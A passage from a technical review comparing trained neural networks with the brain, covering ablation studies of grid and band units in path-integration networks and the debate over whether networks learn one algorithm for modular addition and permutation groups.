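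Removing Dale's law reduced the count from 58 to 3, and letting the network learn its bias terms reduced it to zero. The team suggests that learned biases can suppress activity and so replace the inhibition that grids depend on. But it reports only one count for each altered network, and a count of 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the average for unaltered ones. The maps are more convincing than the counts, because the remaining units in the network without Dale's law had irregular fields or stripes instead of lattices. Repeating both ablations with ten seeds would be a simple way to strengthen the result.

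The same caution applies to a test in which the team varied the number of units that received direct input. Networks with 512, 768, 1,280 and 1,536 such units had 68, 43, 94 and 12 grid-like units, respectively. The last count may be low because grids need enough units without direct input, as the team suggests, or because of an unlucky seed.

The thousand-network sweep varied how fast activity decays, how much noise the units have and how much of the input is masked. Grid-like units were more common with higher noise and failed to appear when masking was heavy, although the abstract reports that grid and place codes coexist across all 1,000 configurations. The sweep used the looser threshold and only one seed per configuration, but averaging over 100 configurations reduces the effect of chance on the broad trends. Its noise levels ran from 0 to 0.45, while the main run used 0.8, so the sweep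 does not show how small changes in the main run's settings would affect its result.

Grid-like and place-like units still emerged with the motion input removed completely. Sensory inputs change smoothly along a path, so the network can infer movement from them, and it also gets new evidence about its location at every step. The objective may still favour a code that movement can update. But a network without motion input is not doing path integration in the usual sense of adding up its own movements, and its grids are weak evidence that path integration is required.

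Only one module formed. This agrees with Dorrell and Whittington's account if squared prediction error with a linear output counts as a linear objective. That seems reasonable, although they did not analyse this network.

### Several routes, or a search that stops at grids?

Dorrell and Whittington regard the variety of these models as a strength. Researchers have expressed accurate coding, path integration and biological limits in different ways, and grids have kept appearing. A result that depended on one arbitrary setting should not persist across so many changes of method.

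That argument is weaker because researchers knew the answer when they chose the objectives, as in the earlier work. This gives a group a reason to change its objective if it obtains irregular maps and to publish if it obtains grids. Readers cannot tell how many plausible objectives failed first. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* reports this process unusually openly. The team first connected an existing kind of place-cell network to a second region that received velocity, and the second region developed stripes and irregular fields. Grids appeared after they revised the architecture, the motion input, the connections and the biases. Their ablations suggest that the connections and biases mattered most.

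*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) nevertheless describes a network as "compelled" to develop a structured code with hexagonal patterns when it predicts its future sensory state. In the thousand-network sweep, some networks trained on a similar objective did not develop grids, so prediction alone does not guarantee grids.

Tests on findings that did not guide the search are more informative than another objective that produces grids. Some of these favour the new models:

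- **Larger rooms.** Schaeffer and colleagues' grids kept their periods in boxes well beyond the range of training.
- **Angles between modules.** Dorrell and colleagues calculated that neighbouring modules should differ in orientation by about 4°, with a range of 3° to 8°. Existing recordings showed many small offsets, though the comparison was rudimentary.
- **A maze with parallel corridors.** In the sensory-prediction network, grids broke into separate pieces in the corridors and recovered in the open arena, as they do in rats. The abstract says that this happened without retraining, but the network's weights continued to change for 100,000 updates in each phase.

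In three-dimensional space, the theory of Dorrell and colleagues predicts a regular lattice, but recordings from bats and rats show fields without a regular global order. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that the animals navigate suboptimally there. That may be true, but a theory that attributes matches to optimal navigation and mismatches to suboptimal navigation needs independent evidence of which to expect. The sensory-prediction network matched the recordings better, with local order resembling that found in flying bats.

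The main ingredients of the successful models overlap, which explains part of their agreement:

| Model | Telling places apart | Movement | Limits on the code | Lattices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pettersen and colleagues, without path integration | match short distances | none | non-negative, fixed length, capacity term | hexagonal, not aligned |
| Dorrell and colleagues | nonlinear separation | one matrix per movement | non-negative, bounded activity, few waves | several hexagonal modules |
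| Schaeffer and colleagues | nonlinear separation | matrix computed from velocity | non-negative, fixed length, capacity loss | three modules |
| *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* | predict the next sensory input | recurrent, motion input optional | non-negative, noise, Dale's law | one module |

All four models use non-negative activity and some limit on capacity. Biology supports the first well, and also the second in general terms, since neurons are finite in number and use energy. The particular limits are much less settled. A capacity loss, a conformal term and a fixed bias are different assumptions, and removing one can change the number of modules, make the lattices square or eliminate them. Every model whose grids form aligned modules by design has a rule for updating the code with movement, and both models that develop several modules use a nonlinear loss.

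The argument that grids follow from the task is therefore strongest when the task is broader than the one the early papers described, and it is stronger for modules than for hexagons. An animal that must track its position over a large area with few neurons has good reason to use shifted copies of a firing pattern and more than one spacing. Whether the pattern should also be hexagonal depends on assumptions that still differ between models.

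Models with a separate matrix for each movement also lack conjunctive cells, which pass activity between grid cells in the leading circuit models. A matrix that changes with velocity shifts the activity through the weights instead, so no unit needs to respond to direction. Dorrell and Whittington note that such an architecture cannot reproduce conjunctive cells as it stands, and suggest that gating groups of neurons by movement could implement the same rule more realistically. No model that derives grids from an objective has yet been shown to update its position through conjunctive grid cells.

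## Whether grid units do the position tracking

If trained networks do not update their position through conjunctive grid cells, they must update it some other way, which might not involve the grid units at all. A rate map shows where a unit is active, but not whether the rest of the network uses that activity. Researchers test this by damaging a trained network and measuring what it can no longer do.

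In an ablation, researchers remove a class of units, usually by setting their connection weights to zero, and measure how much the error in the network's position estimate grows. Removing units usually does some damage because the remaining weights adapted to them during training, so the researchers also remove the same number of units at random. A class matters for the task to the extent that removing it increases the error more than removing the random set does.

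The timing of the error also helps distinguish damaged tracking from a damaged readout. Mistakes in adding up movements accumulate, so damage to the tracking should produce an error that grows with every step. If the network still tracks its position but reads it out badly, the error should be about as large at the start of a path as at the end.

Ablation can understate or overstate what a class of units contributes. Removing the class does little harm if other units duplicate its function, and it can do great harm even if the class only supplied steady input that kept other units active. The result also applies only to the ablated network, since another network may solve the same task with different units.

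### Band units on a torus

In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained the standard network of Sorscher and colleagues, with its 4,096 ReLU units and DoS target, in three environments at once. All three were the same 2.2 m square and differed only in the positions of the 512 simulated place cells, which the team drew at random for each environment. This imitates global remapping, in which an animal's place cells rearrange unpredictably when it enters a different room. The network learned to track its position in all three environments, and some of its units developed hexagonal maps.

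The team then grouped the units by the rotational symmetry of their maps. After setting aside 954 silent units and 11 with unusually high activity, they obtained 18 clusters. Three of these contained band units, and the stripes in each were at about 60° to those in the other two. The team combined these three clusters by hand into a set of 604 units. The activities of all 604 units at a given position in the arena can be treated as one point in a high-dimensional space. The points for all positions formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The same units formed a torus in every environment, and their stripes changed orientation by less than 2° on average from one environment to another.

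Recordings from real grid-cell modules also show a torus, but the network's high-scoring grid units did not form one. Of the 604 units with the highest grid scores, 56 were also in the band set, compared with about 89 expected by chance, so the grid and band units are largely separate populations.

To test which units the network needs for tracking position, Schøyen and colleagues disabled units in steps of ten and measured the position error after 20 time steps. Removing high-scoring grid units increased the error about as much as removing random units, while removing band units increased it much more. The torus remained after 50 band units were removed, though one of its holes was less distinct. After 200 were removed, the torus broke down and the network lost almost all of its ability to track position, whereas removing 200 random units left the torus intact.

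The random sets were drawn from all 4,096 units, so almost a quarter of the units in them were silent, and removing a silent unit changes nothing. The random baseline therefore somewhat understates the damage from removing active units. This slightly exaggerates the importance of the band units, but it strengthens the result for grid units, since removing them did no more damage than removing a random set. Some of the modest damage from removing grid units or random units may also come from losing band units. On average, a random set of 200 units contains about 29 band units, and 200 units drawn from the grid set contain about 19.

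When the team removed 100 grid-like units, the error stayed almost flat over time. The team suggests that these units help turn a position into the required place-cell pattern, which would be a readout role. Two small clusters of border-like units also had a large effect on the error, but the team did not pursue them.

Schøyen and colleagues nevertheless write that the emergence of grid cells during training suggests these cells are necessary for optimal path integration. Their own pruning results are a good reason to reject that inference. They repeated each pruning experiment 30 times, but apparently on one trained network, so the repeats do not show how much the result varies between seeds. The shared torus also had limits. Networks trained in 10 or 50 environments had fainter spatial patterns and larger errors, so they did not seem to learn one mechanism that works in any number of environments.

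### How one-dimensional integrators track a two-dimensional position

Dorrell and Whittington explain the band units as parts of one-dimensional integrators. Band units with the same stripe direction and spacing differ only in how far their stripes are shifted. They form a ring when ordered by shift, because a shift of one full spacing leads back to the first unit. The connections within the ring keep a single bump of activity in place, and velocity input moves it around the ring. Experimenters have found this kind of circuit, called a ring attractor, in the fruit fly, where it tracks the direction the fly is facing.

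A ring responds only to the part of a movement that crosses its stripes. As an example, take two rings with a stripe spacing of 80 cm. Ring A measures distance towards the east, and ring B measures distance along a line 60° north of east. The animal walks 20 cm east and then 20 cm north:

| Movement | Distance along A | Turn of A | Distance along B | Turn of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 cm east | 20 cm | 90° | 10 cm | 45° |
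| 20 cm north | 0 cm | 0° | 17.3 cm | 78° |
| Total | 20 cm | 90° | 27.3 cm | 123° |

Ring A gives the eastward distance directly, x = 20 cm. The distance along B is 0.5x + 0.866y = 27.3 cm, so y = (27.3 − 10)/0.866 = 20 cm. Only the two rings together represent the full position, up to the point where the pattern repeats.

Two angles also specify a point on a torus, one for position around the ring and the other for position around the tube. Band units can therefore produce a torus even if none has a hexagonal map. A torus in a network's activity is thus not by itself evidence that grid units are tracking position.

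Hexagonal maps take only one more step. The angle for a third set of stripes, at 120°, is the difference between the other two (123° − 90° = 33°), so it needs no separate integrator. A unit that adds the three signals and is active only when the sum is high has a hexagonal map, with a spacing of about 92 cm in this example. Training on a DoG-like target, which rewards such maps, may therefore add grid units to band units that already track the position.

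Rings also need fewer units than a sheet. Two rings of 20 units each need 40 units, whereas a sheet with one unit for every combination of angles needs 400. This could partly explain why training arrives at rings, although the standard loss does not directly reward using fewer units.

### What the grid units contribute

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced how velocity signals pass through a trained network. They grouped the units by their rate maps, cut the connections between groups, and analysed the stable activity patterns within each group. Cutting only the connections from band units to grid units leaves both groups active and tests whether the grid units depend on the band units, whereas removing the band units would also eliminate every other route through them.

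In their account, the band units receive velocity information first. Band and grid units then do path integration together, and the grid units output the location. Chu and colleagues later built a circuit model with the same hierarchy, in which rings of band cells support grid cells downstream.

Both studies give band units a central role in path integration, but they differ on grid units. Schøyen and colleagues found grid units close to dispensable, while in Chu and colleagues' account they help with the integration and supply the output. The two accounts of the output are compatible, because every hidden unit in the standard architecture connects to the readout, so band units and the remaining grid units could supply the output when some grid units are missing. The disagreement about integration is more substantial. If grid units help to add up movements, removing enough of them should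 make the error grow along the path, but Schøyen and colleagues saw almost no growth after removing 100. Removing all the grid units and tracking the error over long paths could settle this.

In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) provide a check across seeds, using five standard networks trained in a single environment. They removed the 5% to 25% of units with the highest grid, border or band scores and compared the errors with those after ten random removals per network. Removing band units increased the error more than removing random units at every percentage tested. Every network without its top band units had a larger error than every randomly damaged one, because the p-value was the lowest that a comparison of 5 errors with 50 can give. The same was true of border units, so the few border-like units that Schøyen and colleagues left aside deserve more attention.

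At 5% (about 205 units), there was no clear difference between removing grid units and removing random units, but from 10% (about 410 units) upwards, removing grid units did significantly more harm. Schøyen and colleagues pruned at most 360 units, so the two studies may agree over the range they share, although their results seem to contradict each other. The classes in Redman and colleagues' networks also overlapped, since the units with the highest band and border scores had some grid structure too. Some of the harm from removing "grid units" could therefore have come from losing units that also served as band units.

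### Tracking position with weak grid units or none

Four members of the Schøyen team later built a network that tracks its position without any grid units, described in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*. A fixed rule assigns each output unit a centre, the average of the positions where the unit is active, weighted by its activity. The position estimate is the average of all the centres, weighted by the units' current activity. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate and penalises activity in the recurrent units. The output units developed place-like maps, although the designers did not prescribe place-cell targets. The recurrent units with clear spatial tuning mostly responded to borders.

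The network receives its velocity and a label for the room, but never its starting position, so it has to combine its movements with what it has learned about the room's shape. For example, if it has moved 1.5 m east in a room 2 m wide, it must have started in the westernmost half metre. The task therefore differs somewhat from pure path integration. In the published reviews of *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, a reviewer asked how the error stays low for so long when errors in adding up movements normally compound. Knowing where the walls are could help the network correct some of these errors.

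In open rooms, the centres of this network's place fields did cluster at the points of a hexagonal lattice. But no single unit had a hexagonal map, so a search for high grid scores would have missed the pattern.

Redman and colleagues instead changed the task, training networks to track two agents moving through the same arena, with the sum of the two agents' place-cell activities as the target. These networks had lower grid scores and higher border and band scores than networks that tracked one agent. Many of their most grid-like maps resembled honeycombs, and the torus was no longer clearly present. Other units responded to the position of one agent relative to the other. Removing these units did more harm than removing random units at every level tested, while removing grid units never did more harm than removing random ones.

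These networks could still track a single agent to within 10 cm on average, although their grid units were weak. Networks trained on one agent had an error of about 1 m when they had to track two. The team had also reduced the penalty on large weights by a factor of 100, but grid scores remained lower and border scores higher when they restored the original penalty. The target kept its centre-surround shape, so losing that shape cannot explain the weaker grids. The added agent is a more likely cause, which suggests that the task influences which units appear, even though it does not require strong grid units.

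### The brain's update mechanism

In the leading circuit models of the brain, grid cells update the position estimate themselves. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) describes such models, in which velocity shifts the state of the whole grid network, so losing the grid cells would end the tracking. The mouse experiments with disrupted grid cells support this, as does the finding that damage to the whole medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration. All three referees of Dorrell and Whittington's review thought it overstated this evidence, partly because path integration is hard to isolate in rodents, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone it down. The more specific evidence on wiring fits updating through conjunctive grid cells in the brain, whereas standard trained networks seem to rely on band units. Dorrell and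 Whittington conclude that the brain and these networks probably use fundamentally different mechanisms. Chu and colleagues instead propose that the brain also has band cells upstream of its grid cells. This is possible, since experimenters have reported band cells in rodents, but the proposal would also have to account for the measured wiring.

Cells can also carry the relevant information when their rate maps show no pattern. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation despite switching reference frames* (2025), mice performed a homing task during which their grid cells showed no grid pattern in ordinary rate maps, but the researchers could decode the animals' movements from the cells' joint activity. This shows that a rate map can be as poor a guide to function in the brain as in a network, though decoding does not prove that these cells updated the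 animals' estimate of their position.

Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether a network has the same tuning as the brain and whether it works in the same way. Rate maps can provide evidence of shared tuning, but testing for a shared mechanism requires interventions for which the rival mechanisms predict different errors. For example, researchers could remove the band units of two orientations and keep those of the third. If the network relies on one-dimensional integrators, it should still register movement across the remaining stripes but lose track of movement along them. If a sheet of grid units tracks position instead, the error should not depend on direction in this way.

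## Whether networks learn one algorithm for modular addition

A trained network and a brain can have similar rate maps but update position in different ways. Interpretability researchers have had much the same dispute about modular addition, a task simple enough that they can write the competing mechanisms as short formulas.

Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 makes 2 because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b mod n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. The network receives two numbers from 0 to n − 1 and must select the right answer from n options.

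Modular addition became a popular task to study because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed small networks that had grokked the task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Nanda's team found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights and activity, and concluded that the networks placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. The task suits this kind of analysis because it has few possible inputs (3,481 for n = 59), mathematicians completely understand its structure, and no linear network can solve it.

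The universality hypothesis says that networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. Checking whether other networks find the same solution to modular addition helps test it. If they differ even on this task, a mechanism found in one toy model is a poor guide to how another works.

### Adding numbers and adding movements

Modular addition and path integration are versions of one problem. A group is a set of elements that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a dial or the steps of an animal. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that receive a sequence of group elements and must output their combined effect. This task is modular addition when the elements are two turns of a dial with n positions, and path integration when they are a series of displacements.

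Waves appear in both kinds of network because the movement rule of Dorrell and colleagues requires one fixed matrix per move to update the code from any position, and pairs of cosine and sine waves meet that requirement on a dial as well as on a floor. In mathematics, a representation of a group is a set of matrices that combine as the group's elements do, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller parts. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are waves of different frequencies.

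Marchetti and colleagues proved that two-layer networks that start from very small weights learn one irreducible representation at a time. For modular addition, they first learn the frequency with the most power in the encoding of the numbers. The modeller chooses that encoding, so it plays a similar role to the readout target in the grid-cell networks. The usual choice is one-hot encoding, a list of n numbers with a 1 in the position of the encoded number and zeros elsewhere. It has equal power at every frequency, so the random initial weights presumably determine which frequency the network learns first.

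The evidence is thinner for path integration, which requires many steps. Marchetti and colleagues constructed a recurrent network that combines elements one by one. They did not prove that training leads to this construction, but networks they trained on a two-dimensional grid that wraps around at its edges partly matched it. In *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*, Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026) report that hidden units in such recurrent networks divide into modules, one for each irreducible representation, with evenly spread phases. For movement on a floor, each of these representations is a plane wave, so each module is a set of units with the same stripes. Such a module resembles a ring of band units more than a module of grid cells.

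### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks use at least two algorithms for modular addition. Both begin in the same way. The network turns each number into an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and two of the embedding's dimensions place the number on a circle:

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/n

The frequency k is a whole number. On an ordinary clock, n is 12 and k is 1, so each number is 30° further round than the last.

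The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It needs the products of the coordinates, because cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

Q = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm adds the two vectors instead, or equivalently takes their midpoint:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

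The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, or directly opposite, so the network has to double the midpoint's angle to get the sum. On the 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is at 60°, and doubling that gives 120°, which is 4. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4. Their midpoint is at 240°, directly opposite the first one, and doubling that gives 480°, or 120° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

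Doubling the angle does not require multiplication. The network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 1 + 7, the inputs lie at 30° and 210°, opposite each other. The clock algorithm adds the angles and gets 240°, which is 8. In the pizza algorithm, the two vectors cancel and the factor is zero, so every candidate answer gets the same score. The pairs 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint, although their sums are 10 and 0.

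When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another.

### Whether attention selects the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with n = 59. In a transformer, attention layers pass information between the positions of the input, and the network computes from the input how much to pass. Because those amounts multiply the information passed on, attention can supply the products that the clock needs. The team controlled it with an attention rate α:

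M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M is the learned attention pattern and J is a constant pattern that weights all positions equally. At α = 1 the transformer is standard, and at α = 0 its attention only adds the inputs together.

Two measures separated the algorithms. Gradient symmetry compares how the score responds to small changes in the two embeddings, and it is close to 1 for the pizza. Distance irrelevance is low if the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, as it does in the pizza formula. The team described one network of each type in detail:

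| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six main embedding dimensions | 91.4% | 100% |

When the team kept only one circle at a time in the first network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

Over many training runs, networks with low attention rates learned the pizza algorithm and those with high rates learned the clock algorithm. The switch came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the balance between attention and the ordinary layers determines which algorithm a network learns. It does not strictly determine it, since one transformer 1,024 units wide used the pizza algorithm even with fully learned attention.

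These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed the team's test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues among its examples. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the test requires each of the four main directions in the embedding to be a nearly pure wave. A network whose directions mix two frequencies fails even if its embedding consists entirely of waves.

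### One kind of neuron with two arrangements of phases

McCracken and colleagues challenged the idea that the two algorithms are separate. They fitted waves to individual neurons in transformers and in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention. In the first layer after the embeddings, nearly all neurons in every architecture received an input of the form

N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φL) + cos(2πfb/n + φR)

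where f is the neuron's frequency, and φL and φR are its phases for the two inputs. When the team replaced the neurons of trained MLPs with such waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of learning rates and weight penalties. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, derived the consequences for all neurons that share a frequency. Write θa for 2πfa/n and θb for 2πfb/n. By the angle-addition formula,

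N = cos φL cos θa − sin φL sin θa + cos φR cos θb − sin φR sin θb

If every neuron has equal phases, φL = φR = φ, this reduces to

N = cos φ (cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ (sin θa + sin θb)

All the neurons are then mixtures of two quantities, the coordinates of the vector sum in the pizza algorithm. Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these coordinates fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons encode all four coordinates, cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. These specify one point on each of two circles, and all such pairs of points form a torus. Neither case produces the clock's single circle, because that requires products of the coordinates.

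The disc and the torus are the ends of a continuum. If a neuron's phases differ by δ, a share cos²(δ/2) of its variance lies in the disc's two coordinates. If the phases are independent, this share averages one half, so each of the four directions on the torus has a quarter of the variance. The disc accounts for 99% of the variance only if the phases typically differ by less than about 11.5°, or about two positions on a circle of 59.

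The team tested this at n = 59 with four architectures: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that concatenate them. The transformers were the two models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the MLP with added embeddings and in both transformers, including the one labelled a clock, two components explained more than 99% of the variance among neurons of the same frequency. In the MLP with concatenated embeddings, four components each explained about 25%.

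They then recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most in 703 trained networks of each architecture, according to their appendix. For a neuron with equal phases, that pair has a = b. The pairs clustered around equal inputs in three architectures and spread widely in the concatenated one. A measure of the difference between distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer and between 0.17 and 0.29 for every comparison with the concatenated MLPs. A separate analysis counted the holes in the shapes formed by the activity, using 100 seeds for each of several depths. It again found mostly discs in the first layer of three architectures and tori in the concatenated networks. In deeper layers, all four developed circles, though discs sometimes persisted in the first three.

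### How the phases change the output

The phases also affect which inputs the network finds hard. In McCracken and colleagues' model, a neuron contributes to candidate answer c with a weight proportional to cos(θc + φL + φR), with the signs of the phases as above. If squaring replaces the ReLU to keep the algebra short, averaging over many neurons with evenly spread phases gives these scores:

| Phases | Score of candidate c |
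| --- | --- |
| Equal | cos²((θa − θb)/2) · cos(θa + θb − θc) |
| Independent | ½ cos(θa + θb − θc) |

The first score is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value, and the second is half the clock formula. For 1 + 7, the first score is zero for every candidate, while the second is still highest for 8. A network can therefore produce the clock's output without multiplication in an attention layer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks, showing that with independent phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the layer widens.

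Zhong and colleagues found that one-layer networks with concatenated embeddings behaved very differently from those with added embeddings. In the networks with concatenated embeddings, the scores of correct answers barely depended on a − b. They left this observation for future work, but independent phases would account for it because they make the scores barely depend on a − b.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that constant and learned attention implement the same algorithm, and that the clock circuit does not occur naturally in practice. The shared disc is strong evidence that attention does little of the angle addition in these transformers. The broader conclusion goes too far, for three reasons:

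- **The output differs.** With a single circle isolated, the accuracy of the released clock network did not depend on a − b, while that of the pizza network dropped to zero at some distances. A disc in the first layer does not explain this difference.
- **Some neurons do carry the sum.** The team found neurons under learned attention that combined the usual form with a wave in a + b, and it describes attention as a weak nonlinearity.
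- **The older measures still separate the groups.** For gradient symmetry, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.78, which the paper's own table labels a very strong difference, although its text calls the distance small. Individual networks did overlap.

The form of attention therefore seems to change how far a transformer departs from the pizza algorithm. Concatenating the embeddings instead of adding them has a larger effect, because it replaces the disc with a torus. Both are the modeller's choices, since the task requires the same answers in every case.

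### The dispute over permutations

A similar argument concerns permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects. The group of permutations of five objects has 120 elements, and unlike in modular addition, the order of combining them affects the result.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposed a single algorithm for all groups. The network turns each of the two inputs into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm generalises the clock. Chughtai and colleagues reported finding the matrices of the two inputs in the embeddings and the matrix of their product in the hidden activity.

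*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, disputed this. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team examined networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. A coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, all permutations that move object 5 to place 2 form a coset. If the first permutation does this, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, together they move object 5 to place 4. Only 24 of the 120 possible permutations do that, and similar facts about other objects narrow them down to one.

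The coset and representation descriptions overlap more than the dispute suggests. One can write a permutation of five objects as a 5 × 5 table, with a 1 in each entry that matches an object to its new position and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying two such tables gives the table of the combined permutation, and each entry shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. The table splits into a constant part and an irreducible representation made of 4 × 4 matrices. Neurons that respond to these cosets therefore also respond to entries of a representation, so finding either pattern does not show which calculation the network performs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits later work by Wilson Wu and colleagues with reconciling the two accounts.

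Jeong and colleagues instead worked out in advance what the task requires of the embeddings. For the group of permutations of five objects, symmetry leaves two equally good minimal candidates, each a 16-dimensional subspace of a 120-dimensional space. When they confined a network's embeddings to one of these, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. They also calculated that if the embeddings distinguish only even permutations from odd ones, the later layers can get at most 1 in 60 pairs right. In networks trained without intervention, the embeddings moved towards the predicted subspace long before test accuracy rose.

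This is better evidence for task structure than a pattern found after training, because the prediction came first and could have failed. But it applies only to the embeddings and does not show whether the later layers multiply matrices or intersect cosets.

*A Toy Model of Universality* found that networks differed from run to run in which representations they learned and in what order. The theory of Marchetti and colleagues predicts that networks learn smaller representations first. But with one-hot inputs and only two elements to combine, a representation of dimension 4 has an advantage of just 12% over one of dimension 5, which may explain why any such preference was hard to see. The advantage grows with longer sequences.

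### How much the task fixes

Modular addition with a prime n leaves much more freedom. By Jeong and colleagues' definition, every frequency gives an equally good minimal solution, so there are 29 candidates for n = 59. The symmetry of the task favours waves but does not determine their frequencies.

A network usually needs several frequencies because a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With n = 59 and the clock formula, a single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994. Adding the scores for the three frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' pizza example (3, 17 and 44) gives the correct answer 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94. McCracken and colleagues derived an approximate rule that about ln n randomly chosen frequencies give a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores below the correct one by at least 15% of the maximum score. This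 is about 4 frequencies for n = 59 and 8 or 9 for n = 5,000. In their trained networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies also grew roughly as the logarithm of n.

That growth depends on the architecture. MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned nearly all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or another hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. When n is around 60, a learned embedding with 128 dimensions does not limit which functions the network can compute, so the difference must come from training. A researcher who had studied only one of these set-ups could easily have attributed its number of frequencies to the task.

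The number of neurons used also varies between networks. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation rather than the pizza algorithm, as expected from the networks' concatenated inputs. But networks trained with the standard rule used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons. Equalising the size of the learning signal each neuron received raised this to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

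| Property | What it varied with |
| --- | --- |
| Waves in the first layer | little, although some transformers lacked clean circles |
| Which frequencies | the training run |
| Number of frequencies | n, input encoding, depth |
| Disc or torus | adding or concatenating the embeddings |
| Number of neurons in use | learning rule |

McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as using one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, called an approximate coset, and the network combines these sets to find the one answer they share. When n was 66, the networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with n, which supports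 the comparison because these frequencies produce exact cosets.

The abstraction unifies clocks, pizzas and tori partly because it is defined broadly. McCracken and colleagues note that any neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so differences among the three could not have counted against the abstraction. Finding that the neurons' responses are not sinusoidal, or that replacing them with sinusoids ruins the network's accuracy, could have. Extending the account to all groups is still a conjecture, because the team did not test the groups between modular addition and permutations.

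Researchers who ask whether two networks use "the same algorithm" should therefore say what they want to predict. The shared waves suggest what to look for in another network trained on modular addition. They are not enough to predict whether it will struggle with nearly opposite numbers, which depends on its phases, or how well it will withstand damage or learn a related task. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, networks that spread the computation over more neurons tolerated the loss of neurons better, while those that concentrated it in fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast.

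## What stays the same across independently trained networks

The networks that learned modular addition all used waves, but they differed in frequencies, phases and the number of neurons in use. Such differences are normal, because training evaluates only a network's outputs, and many sets of weights give the same outputs. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs but differ internally. Before generalising from one network, a researcher has to find out what functionally equivalent networks have in common.

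### Two units with the same output

Suppose that a network has two linear hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and must output an animal's coordinates x and y, measured from the centre of the arena. The simplest solution is h₁ = x and h₂ = y. Another network could rotate this activity by 45° and undo the rotation in its readout:

h₁ = 0.71(x + y), h₂ = 0.71(y − x)

x = 0.71(h₁ − h₂), y = 0.71(h₁ + h₂)

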